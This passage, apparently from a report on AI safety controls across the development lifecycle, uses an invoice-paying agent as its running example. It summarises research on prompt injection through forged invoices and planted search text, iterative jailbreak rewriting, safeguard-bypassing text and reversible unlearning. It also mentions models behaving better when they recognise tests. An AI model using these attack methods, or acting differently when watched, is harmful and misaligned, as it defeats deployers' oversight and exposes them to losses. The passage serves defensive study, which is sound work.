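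The same approach suits the invoice agent, even though it controls money instead of machinery. Before launch, the wholesaler may not know how often the agent will pay a forged invoice. But it knows how much money the agent can move and whether anyone could stop a transfer, which is enough to justify a limit.

### Leverage and information

Acting early gives a company more leverage, because the same effort can change more of the system's later behaviour, while acting late lets the people deciding know more about what will go wrong. These arguments are compatible but favour different stages, so a company that accepts both still has to choose a stage for each control.

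A control belongs at an early stage if it would be hard to add later and its designers need to know little about the deployer. Stop mechanisms, logs and a separate payment connector qualify, since almost any wholesaler would need them. A control can wait if it is easy to change and depends on local facts, like the 5,000-euro limit, since a suitable amount depends on what the wholesaler normally pays. It is often best to split the work, with the agent developer building an adjustable limit early and the wholesaler setting the amount later.

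Controls are difficult to place when they are hard to change and depend on facts that nobody has yet. For example, a model developer might train its model to ignore all instructions inside documents. This would protect the invoice agent, but it could ruin a product that fills in forms by following the instructions printed on them. The model developer could instead provide a setting that lets each agent developer choose. Or an agent developer could start with a small trial, paying ten suppliers under close supervision, to learn from it before the design becomes hard to change.

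Leverage can also be very high late in the lifecycle, when the deployer grants permissions just before launch. If the wholesaler lets the agent read invoices but not pay them, that one decision might remove more payment risk than months of model training.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a formula that helps compare spending on early and late controls:

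**Expected loss per decision = chance of a failure × chance that the failure becomes harm × average severity of the harm**

Better training and testing mostly reduce the chance of a failure. Approval steps, stop mechanisms and faster detection reduce the chance that a failure becomes harm. Suppose the agent mishandles 1 invoice in 100, half of those mistakes lead to a lost payment, and the average loss is 4,000 euros. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.5 × 4,000, or 20 euros per invoice. Halving either chance reduces it to 10 euros, so the wholesaler should prefer whichever improvement is cheaper.

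Srivastava and Sah argue that in highly automated systems, where most failures become harm, companies should shift spending from testing models to controlling their actions. The formula alone doesn't support this, because preventing a failure is worth more when nearly every failure becomes harm. Their conclusion makes sense only if a company that has neglected its runtime controls can improve them cheaply. That may often be true, since the first approval step usually helps more than the fifth, but it depends on the system.

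They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm had released new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah assume that Knight could have lost 500 million dollars, and that a failure had a 90% chance of becoming harm. From the actual loss, they infer a 98% chance that the release would fail. They then estimate the expected loss with two improvements:

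- With kill switches and human approval of unusual orders, the chance that a failure becomes harm falls to 15%, and the expected loss to about 74 million dollars.
- With better testing before release, the chance of a failure falls to 10%, and the expected loss to 45 million dollars.

Testing ranks higher only because the assumed inputs cut one chance nearly tenfold and the other sixfold. The 98% figure is also unreliable, because one loss is not enough to estimate how likely that loss was. The example therefore illustrates the formula but does not establish which control Knight most needed.

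The formula also assumes that the chance of a failure doesn't depend on how automated the system is. Srivastava and Sah note that this may be wrong, for instance if a company tests its most automated systems more thoroughly. The two chances could also affect each other. If the agent makes few mistakes, staff may begin approving its requests without reading them, which would make a rare mistake more likely to get through.

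### Using controls at several stages

Knight could have improved both its testing and its oversight. Multiplying the improved figures gives an expected loss of $7.5 million, far below the result of either improvement alone. The main appeal of controls at several stages is that their effects multiply, but this holds only if the later control works as well on the failures that the earlier one missed as on other failures.

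Suppose the invoice agent's developer trains the model to reject forged invoices, and then adds a scanner that checks each invoice at runtime. Each control misses 10% of forgeries. The chance that both miss is:

**chance that the model misses × chance that the scanner misses what the model missed**

Out of 1,000 forged invoices, the model misses 100. What happens next depends on how the scanner handles those 100.

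| Share of the model's misses that the scanner also misses | Forgeries that pass both | Share of all forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because the misses are independent | 10 | 1% |
| 40%, because the misses partly coincide | 40 | 4% |
| 100%, because both miss the same cases | 100 | 10% |

In the last row, the scanner adds no protection against these forgeries, but the company still has to pay for it. The scanner may also reject genuine invoices, which could annoy suppliers. If each control wrongly rejects 2% of genuine invoices, using both could hold up as many as 4% of them.

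Two controls miss the same cases when they share a weakness. If the scanner runs on the same language model as the agent, wording that gets past one may get past the other. If the developer tuned both on the same collection of forgeries, both may miss a type that the collection lacked. If both read only the invoice, neither can detect that its bank details differ from those on file. Even a human approver can miss the same problem if they see only the agent's summary.

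Controls placed at different stages can still share weaknesses. In the AGENTSAFE framework, for example, the tests and the guardrails both rely on the same risk register. If the team leaves a risk out of the register, both may miss it until an attack or incident reveals it.

Two controls at the same stage can be more independent than two at different stages. The connector could compare each account number with the wholesaler's records, and an employee could phone the supplier about any change. Both checks happen at runtime, but they use different evidence and neither relies on the model's reading of the email. An attacker with access to the wholesaler's records might defeat the connector's check but still be caught by the phone call.

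Deliberate attacks also make average miss rates less useful. An attacker who finds one forgery that passes both controls can send it repeatedly, so a 1% miss rate in testing doesn't mean that 99% of later attacks will fail. Before choosing a second control, the agent developer should collect the forgeries that got past the model and test the scanner on those. A scanner that catches 90% of all forgeries but none of that group is a worse addition than one that catches 50% overall and most of that group.

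## What risk identification can find at each stage

People have to identify a possible failure before they can choose a control for it. How early they can do this depends on the method, because some methods need only a written plan and others need a system already in use.

### Five ways to find risks

Hazard analysis means using a description of a system to work out how it could cause harm. Benchmark evaluation means giving a model a fixed set of inputs and scoring its answers. Red teamers also supply inputs, but they choose them as attacks and can change their approach when an attack fails. Monitoring means watching a system during live use. Incident reporting means telling others about something that went wrong or nearly did.

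| Method | What must exist first | What it might reveal about the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A description of the system and a list of outcomes to avoid | Nobody can stop a payment once the agent has sent it |
| Benchmark evaluation | A trained model, test inputs and a way to score the answers | The model misreads 1 account number in 200 |
| Red teaming | Something that responds to attacks, and a goal for the attacker | A hidden instruction in an invoice changes which account the agent pays |
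| Monitoring | A system in use, records of its actions and some idea of what is normal | Payments to new accounts have doubled since the last update |
| Incident reporting | An event, someone who recognises it and someone to tell | A supplier has received no money since May |

A fixed collection of old attacks is a benchmark, even if a company calls it red teaming. It is useful for comparing two versions of a model. But Ghosh and colleagues treat such collections as a minimum check, since a generic attack may fail only because it doesn't suit the application being tested.

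Benchmarks also tend to ignore how people will use the model. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that occasionally writes a false summary. This may be a low risk for a film review read for pleasure but a high risk for a legal contract.

### Design: analysing a system before it exists

During design there is usually nothing to attack or measure, so analysts find risks mainly through hazard analysis. Researchers have recently applied one such method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to advanced AI. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. While many older methods trace an accident to a failed part, STPA analysts also look for accidents in which every part works. This matters for AI because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading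 to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, each AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four steps. Here is how they might go for the invoice agent.

The analysts begin with losses, outcomes that the people involved would find unacceptable. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) finds losses by listing everyone the agent affects, noting what each one values and turning each value into its opposite. The wholesaler values its money, so one loss is paying someone it doesn't owe. Suppliers value prompt payment, so another loss is paying them late. The analysts then look for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in bad enough circumstances. One hazard is that the agent can pay an account nobody has matched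 to a supplier, because a convincing forged invoice would then be enough to cause a loss. Reversing this hazard gives the safety constraint that the agent must not pay unmatched accounts.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. Controllers can be people, teams or software. The finance director sets limits for the staff, the staff approve or pause the agent's payments, and the agent sends payment orders to the connector. The staff get information back through logs, alerts and bank statements. The drawing alone may expose a problem, such as the employee who approves payments seeing only the agent's own summary of each invoice.

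The third step is to consider four ways each order in the drawing could be unsafe. The table lists them for the staff's order to pause the agent.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff let the agent keep paying while forged invoices arrive |
| Giving it causes a hazard | Staff pause the agent over a false alarm, and suppliers go unpaid |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff pause the agent after the bank has sent the money |
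| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Staff restart the agent while a false account number is still in its notes |

The last step is to work out how each unsafe order could arise. Suppose the staff paused the agent too late. The alert may have sat in a shared mailbox over the weekend, or an employee may have seen it immediately but needed permission from the finance director, who was on a flight. In both cases the alert was correct, the pause button worked and everyone followed the rules. The wholesaler could prevent a repeat by letting any member of the finance team pause the agent, and the connector provider could hold payments to new accounts for a day.

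*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) found the same two kinds of delay when it applied STPA to an internal coding agent at a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. One of its eight hazards was that the safeguards might not match what the model could do. Staff might then shut down the agent only after it had produced something harmful. Testing the model would not reveal this delay, because the fault lies in how long the organisation takes to act.

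Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, which needs only planning documents, to look for gaps in AI companies' published rules. The rules named someone who could expand a model's deployment, but nobody who could reduce it. They acknowledge that companies may have given someone that power without saying so publicly.

Sometimes the results of a hazard analysis are precise enough for a computer to check. Doshi and colleagues studied a calendar agent that moves a meeting because it clashes with a medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in an email to coworkers. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and email tools work properly. The researchers turned the privacy requirement into a rule about which data may reach which tool, and wrote a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. Their software quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data when the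 rule was absent. After they added the rule, the software found no leaks in any sequence up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. This guarantee covers only the model. A real agent would also need correct labels on private data and separate software to apply the rule.

STPA does not have to take much staff time. Mylius cites a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate was made in hindsight, and the pilot was not about AI, but the result suggests that a small team can produce useful findings.

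The method depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They also declined to rank their hazards, because the public record has no figures for how often they occur. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether the approach behind STPA is as useful for AI as it is elsewhere, and warns that the more detailed an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe. For the invoice agent, STPA could show that a forged invoice would be dangerous, but not how often the model would treat one as genuine.

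### Development: testing the model and the assembled system

Measuring how often the model treats forgeries as genuine requires testing the model itself. The model's developer may already have done this, and the agent developer might assume that the results also hold for the finished product.

Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this assumption with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model. They chose 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. They had another model rewrite each request over four rounds, and 15 of the 38 succeeded. They then inserted those 15 prompts at 29 points in the workflow of a six-agent sales-analysis system.

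All 15 prompts had worked on the model alone. Inside the agent system, they worked 57% of the time on average when they appeared as a user's message and 40% when they appeared as a tool's output. Success rates ranged from 13% at the most resistant point to 87% at the weakest. The researchers also used the agent's full context to rewrite 15 requests that had failed against the model alone, and some then succeeded.

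Greater effort may explain part of that last result, since the attackers had five rounds instead of four and many more places to try. The researchers also replayed moments from the agent's work, so they measured harmful answers and not what a live system would have done next. Still, the large differences between the 29 points are hard to attribute to effort, because the researchers used the same 15 prompts at each.

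In the sandboxed phase of their framework, Ghosh and colleagues followed attacks through a complete system, NVIDIA's research assistant. The assistant searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary with more searches and writes a final report. The team defined 22 threat scenarios. In 8, the user asks directly for something harmful or forbidden. In the other 14, the user's request is innocent, but the search results contain text that an attacker has planted.

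Each scenario had 21 attacks, and the researchers ran each attack five times because the assistant doesn't always respond in the same way. That made 2,310 runs. They scored every run after the first summary, after the refinement and in the final report, which gave 6,930 measurements. A score of 0 means the attack had no effect, and 1 means it succeeded completely.

| Where the attack entered | Mean score after the first summary | Mean score in the final report |
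|---|---|---|
| The user's own request | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Planted text in search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The two later steps probably each reduced the risk from planted text by about a third. Ghosh and colleagues describe the reductions as 68% and then 65%, but those would leave a score of about 0.04, and the reported score is 0.17. Their means fit a fall *to* 68% of the first score and then *to* 65% of what remained.

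A language model judged most scenarios. On a sample of 99 final reports, its score matched a person's exactly 76.8% of the time and was within half a point 98% of the time. Its scores averaged 0.27, compared with 0.30 for people. The rise for direct requests, from 0.42 to 0.44, is smaller than that gap, so it is safer to say that the later steps gave no protection than that they made matters worse. The fall for planted text is much larger. The researchers compared the judge with people only on final reports, so its accuracy may have differed at the earlier points.

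The score of 0.38 also doesn't measure the risk from putting a malicious page on the web, because the researchers inserted the planted text straight into the search results, which leaves out the chance that the assistant never finds the page. They did this to see which component resisted an attack. If a test covers only the whole system and the attack fails, the developer can't tell whether the model resisted it or the search tool missed the document.

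These results show that testing the model alone isn't enough to determine how risky a system is. The assistant used the same language model for all its summaries and for the final report, yet the risk from planted text fell by more than half along the way, while the risk from direct requests did not fall. A single score for the model could not have predicted both results, because they also depended on where the attack entered and what happened to the text afterwards. If the developer removed the refinement steps to save money, the model would be unchanged, but planted text would probably do more damage.

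The fall may not carry over to the invoice agent either. The research assistant's tools could only read and search, and later steps could remove bad text before anyone saw the report. No later step can correct a payment once the invoice agent has sent it.

Checking only whether an attack succeeds can also hide risk. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, scored attacks by how far they moved an agent along a harmful sequence of steps. An agent that pays a bill might retrieve it, extract the details, check the account and start a transfer, and an attack could redirect any of these steps. They used partial progress to improve the next attempt, which raised the success rate in a simulated workplace chat system to 77.1%, compared with 58.3% for the strongest earlier automatic method. A company that tested only with the earlier method would have underestimated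 what a better attacker could do.

Zhu and Yang also found that a weaker agent may look safer only because it can't complete the attacker's task. This matters when the developer upgrades the invoice agent's model. The old model might have obeyed a forged instruction but failed to fill in the bank's form, while the new model fills it in correctly.

Testing the model is still worthwhile. Piorkowski and colleagues argue that some risks are present in the model however it is used, so customers can reuse findings about them instead of having to rediscover them. The agent developer then has to test in a sandbox for the risks that its own instructions, tools and data add.

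Some models now show signs of recognising tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to such findings when it cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, passing is weak evidence that it will behave well in use, though failing is still evidence of a fault. A company therefore shouldn't remove the payment limit or stop monitoring a model because it tested well. More realistic tests may help. The same document has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agent.

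### Runtime: what only live use reveals

Testing misses some failures, which then reach users. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar note in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* that real users often behave differently from what developers assumed, and that some faults appear only under particular workloads. The invoice agent might correctly handle test invoices that arrive one at a time, but pay some twice when 600 arrive on the last day of the month and suppliers send reminders.

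Live use can also reveal slow changes in the people and rules around a system. Carlucci and colleagues studied these with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), in which analysts look at how ordinary variations in several activities could combine. They identified four patterns for the internal coding agent:

- **Drift in several safeguards at once.** Staff grant more exceptions, delete alert rules that have never caught anything and review more work in the same time. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster.
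- **A sudden model change.** The company installs a new model overnight, while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
- **Agent-written standards.** The agent writes more and more of the code and tests, and these become the standard for judging its later work.
- **Reviews that start from the agent's explanation.** Even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first may end up confirming it instead of examining the code independently.

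Drift is particularly damaging to controls at several stages because it can weaken them all at the same time. For example, the wholesaler's staff might approve payments faster and raise the 5,000-euro limit, both because the agent has been reliable.

Carlucci and colleagues inferred these patterns from companies' published descriptions of how they work. Only the companies' own records can show whether the patterns occur and how severe they are. Useful records would include the time between an alert and a response, the number and age of exceptions, and how much agent-written code each reviewer has to handle. A test on release day can't measure these trends, because they take weeks or months to develop.

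Monitoring can miss risks or find them too late. According to Pendleton and colleagues, many organisations track basic technical measures but not gradual losses of quality, and frequent false alarms can lead staff to ignore real ones. Carlucci and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both described reviewing their coding agents' sessions after the sessions ended. By then, another employee may already have accepted the agent's code. Such reviews can still identify a risk, but not in time to prevent its first occurrence.

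Incident reports can correct the earlier analysis. Mylius explains that an incident may confirm or contradict the causes analysts expected, and that investigators can reuse the STPA control structure diagram. Suppose a supplier complains about a missing payment, and the wholesaler discovers that the agent had been sending its questions to an employee who left in March. The analysts can add that broken link to the diagram and look for others like it.

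### Should red teaming cover every stage?

The name "red team" comes from military exercises. In US simulations during the Cold War, the red team represented the Soviet Union. The US military later used red teams more broadly, to challenge assumptions that everyone else shared.

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI companies should return to this broader purpose. They think current practice focuses too much on flaws in finished models and misses problems that come from the surrounding system, its users and decisions made before anyone wrote code. They would keep red teaming models, but would also red team the whole system at seven stages. The table gives examples of the kind of question they have in mind.

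| Stage | Question about the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the wholesaler need AI for this, or would ordinary accounting software do? |
| Design | What happens if the agent and the connector disagree about whether a payment went through? |
| Data | Do the sample invoices include handwritten ones and foreign suppliers? |
| Development | Could someone tamper with an outside software library that the product uses? |
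| Deployment | If an update fails, can the staff still pay suppliers? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if the agent slowly became less accurate? |
| Retirement | Who deletes the stored bank details, and does any other system still rely on the agent? |

Majumdar and colleagues would include lawyers, managers and experts in the field as well as engineers, since engineers alone may not notice a legal conflict or a badly chosen purpose. Model tests can also miss risks at retirement, when an agent no longer runs but someone could still steal its stored data.

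The objection is that a term this broad conveys little. If a planning meeting counts as red teaming, a company can truthfully say that it red-teamed its product even if nobody has ever attacked the payment tool. The same meeting could satisfy a law or contract that requires red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment of red teaming, and that some of it may be more performance than substance. Their working definition is structured testing to find flaws, which doesn't fit a discussion about whether to use AI at all.

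*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) offers a partial remedy, a set of questions for anyone planning an exercise: what is being tested and at what stage, what threat and specific vulnerability the testers are looking for, what would count as success, and who is on the team. With these answers, a wholesaler could tell a week of attacks on the finished agent from an afternoon of discussion, whatever the supplier called them.

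Majumdar and colleagues make a strong case for questioning early decisions. The STPA examples support it, because several of the faults were visible in a drawing. Their case for calling all of this red teaming is weaker. Questioning a plan is closer to hazard analysis, and using that name would make clear that no one has attacked anything yet. At every stage, though, the people asking the questions should be free to disagree with the people who made the plan, as in red teaming, since a team that analyses its own design may overlook the assumptions it started with.

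### Matching each risk to the people who can identify it

A company that examines every stage still has to decide who should look for which risk. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM propose linking each risk to the part of the system it comes from, the earliest stages at which someone has enough information to identify it, and that person's role. People join and leave a project as it proceeds, and their knowledge may be lost when they go, so it makes sense to ask each group about risks while it is still there.

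They tried this with five risks: false statements, toxic output, vulnerability to planted or manipulative instructions, limits on how a customer may use the model, and personal information in data. A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, linked them to three stages and listed 14 conditions under which the risks could arise. The team then turned the conditions into a questionnaire for each stage.

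| Stage | Who answers | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the use | Product owners, experts in the field or ordinary users | Whether people outside the company will supply some of the model's input |
| Obtaining the model | Data scientists | Whether the model developer screened the training data for toxic material |
| Building the application | Data scientists | Whether the model's licence allows this use |

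For example, a tourist visitor centre might want a chatbot. Before anyone chooses a model, the project owner already knows that strangers will type questions into the chatbot, so they can list manipulative instructions as a potential risk. The company can't check whether the licence permits its intended use until it has settled on both the use and the model.

For the invoice agent, the same approach would identify some risks much earlier than a testing schedule would. The wholesaler knows from the first meeting that invoices come from outside and that a forger could write one. It needs a red team only to learn how well the product resists forged invoices.

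Five risks and one small panel are enough to illustrate the proposed method but not to show that it finds more risks than other methods. Piorkowski and colleagues also leave out risks that don't come from a particular part of the system, such as effects on jobs. The questionnaires work only if someone has the answers. A data scientist asked how the model developer screened its training data may have to write "Not found in the documentation". Piorkowski and colleagues would still list toxic output as a potential risk in that case, because nothing shows that the model is free of it, but they leave the final decision to the organisation.

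## Which safety controls can be built in before release

Once a company knows how its system could fail, it can build in safeguards before release. But other people then change the system. The agent developer writes its own instructions for the model, the wholesaler connects its own accounts, and if the model developer has published the weights, anyone can retrain the model. As a result, a control that passed every test on the model developer's servers may no longer be in place when the agent starts paying invoices.

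### The survival test

A good test of any embedded control is whether it still works after everything the next party can do to the system. That includes what the party's contract forbids, because someone planning a cyberattack will ignore the licence.

To apply the test, a company lists the changes the next party could make, makes them to a copy of the system and measures again how well the control works. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights. Editing the system prompt changes the standing instructions the model receives before each task. Adding a tool lets the model do new things and often gives it new information, such as documents from a search tool.

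The safety controls that a developer can build in before release depend on how it releases the model. A closed model stays on servers that the developer controls. Customers can write system prompts and connect tools, but they can fine-tune the model only if the developer offers that service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and make all of these changes on their own computers without telling anyone, and the developer can't recall the copies.

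Few controls withstand every attempt to remove them, so the most useful test result is the effort removal takes, such as the number of examples, hours or experts needed. A company should also test whether fine-tuning can weaken controls by accident. For example, an agent developer that fine-tunes a model to read invoices better might weaken its refusals without noticing.

### Filtering the training data

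The earliest of these controls is to remove text about a dangerous subject from the data before training begins. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge collection of text. Without the removed text, the model has little to learn that subject from.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. One model saw the unfiltered text. For the others, a program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a small AI classifier in the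 last part of training to keep harmless documents that contained these terms. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics like dual-use virology, a safer stand-in for real weapons knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that did not show the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. They found no loss of general ability on tests of reading, common sense and academic subjects other than biology, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

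They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles, as an ordinary customer might do, didn't restore the knowledge at all.

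The attack still takes little computing power in absolute terms, about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the data to be harder to get. Other researchers spent more than $200,000 producing the question set and its accompanying documents, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

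Even this much resistance to fine-tuning is in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that two models can hold the same information while their weights respond differently to further training. In its experiments, changing the unfiltered model's parameterization, the way its weights encode what it computes, took little compute and gave the model the same apparent resistance. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. This doesn't affect the clear evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning. But developers shouldn't treat 10,000 steps as a guaranteed minimum, because that figure may depend on the attack.

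Developers can go further than filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered text and mixed in training steps that made them worse at predicting medical papers. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues had less success adding deliberately false biology documents, which often raised the model's scores. They suspect the documents made the model familiar enough with biology to guess better.

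Filtering training data fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool could supply such text automatically. The researchers note that a person with the same search tool could have found the text themselves, which limits how much the model adds. The model adds more if it can explain a paper that the person can't understand.

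Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a developer can filter those documents out, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. This is a hypothesis, but it would explain the conflicting results.

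Some developers of biology models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. The paper also cites evidence that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger language models. But those models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, so the evidence doesn't establish whether this holds for a model a thousand times larger.

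### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a model of about that size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training. It traced the skill to security material in the mid-training data, which a model sees after the main part of pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

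The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. It had three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
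| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that another Chinese open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. The removal therefore left K3.1 Pro scoring below a rival that anyone could already use.

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The rest of the gain may have come from general coding practice, since finding a flaw in a program takes similar understanding to fixing one. The filter may also have missed some security material, and the model could still use what K3 had learned earlier. The three scores aren't enough to separate these explanations, but all of the explanations suggest that a skill is harder to remove than a set of facts when most of what it requires is also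 needed for legitimate work.

How much a partial removal helps depends on its goal. It does little to stop an attacker who needs only one working exploit and can choose among many targets. Out of ten programs like those in the test, the attacker could expect to break into eight instead of nine. Moonshot had the more modest aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). A small reduction can be enough for that if closed models are already ahead. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests on simulated networks, the released model matched a closed model that Anthropic had launched in June. So Moonshot may have met its goal while giving the public a tool about as capable as a leading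 company's model from a few months earlier.

Moonshot's comparison also covers only the model as released, so it does not measure how much fine-tuning would restore the lost 9.5 points. It could well take less fine-tuning than for biology, because descriptions of software flaws and working exploits are widely available online.

### Safety signals during pretraining

A developer can change how a model encounters harmful text instead of deleting the text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, did this in three ways. They had a language model rewrite harmful passages to keep the useful facts and explain the danger. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a special marker through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to expect the marker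 in harmful content.

To test when this material should enter, they pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced the material at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out everything harmful.

Sam and colleagues then compared two kinds of inference, the process by which a trained model produces text. Ordinary inference picks each token at random from the ten most likely. The safety-aware method, SafeBeam, develops ten continuations at once and discards the half in which the model gives the harmful-content marker the highest probability of coming next. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

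| Test | Ordinary inference | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Completing harmful text, straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
| Harmful requests, after training to follow instructions | 20% or 60% | Start |
| Harmful requests, after fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | Start |
| Requests with attack text optimised against the model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The mathematics row is a small test of whether safety lasts through later fine-tuning, because a customer might fine-tune a model on mathematics without considering safety. Under ordinary inference, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe immediately after pretraining. This fits the idea that deleting harmful text doesn't teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

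The best timing probably differs because the two methods rely on different things the model has learned. Ordinary inference depends on the model's own tendency to write safe text. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language, but may learn only shallow rules if they are introduced too early. SafeBeam depends on how well the model predicts the marker, and starting earlier gives it more training at this. Consistent with this, the researchers found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could best separate safe from harmful text when marked text had been present from the start.

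These explanations are still untested, and a model that starts earlier also sees more safety material, so timing isn't the only thing that changed. Sam and colleagues reply that more material didn't consistently make models safer. That is a good answer for ordinary inference, where the middle starting points often did best, but a weaker one for SafeBeam, where the model with the most marked text did best on three of the four tests.

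Adding the safety material did not obviously reduce the models' general ability. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% when it was added from the start of training, 36.7% when it was added 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60% of the way through, and 36.1% with safe text only. But the models were weak, solving at most 7.4% of the mathematics problems, so the tests could easily have missed damage to more advanced skills.

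Timing should also depend on who will run the model. A company with a closed model can use SafeBeam for every customer, so it has a reason to start early. If a company publishes its weights, users can run the model with ordinary inference instead, so the results for a start at around 20% are more relevant. Anyone planning a large model should treat that figure as a starting point for their own experiments, because the study tested only one small model size.

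### Safety training after pretraining

Most refusals come from training done after pretraining. In a common method, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. This later training is far cheaper than redoing pretraining, and developers can repeat it whenever someone finds a new problem.

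Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves most of its knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get past the refusal. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model gave harmful help for only 0.3% of direct requests. Adding the same short text each time raised the figure to as much as 99.4%, without retraining the model.

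Attackers may also hide instructions in material that an agent reads, such as the forged invoice. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks became less successful over time in developers' own tests. An attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025.

Fine-tuning can remove more than refusals. Some developers use "unlearning" to try to suppress knowledge that a finished model already has, but according to Bengio and colleagues, other people can reverse these methods by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. They also describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. An agent developer therefore needs to repeat the general safety tests after fine-tuning, even if the new examples concern only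 invoices.

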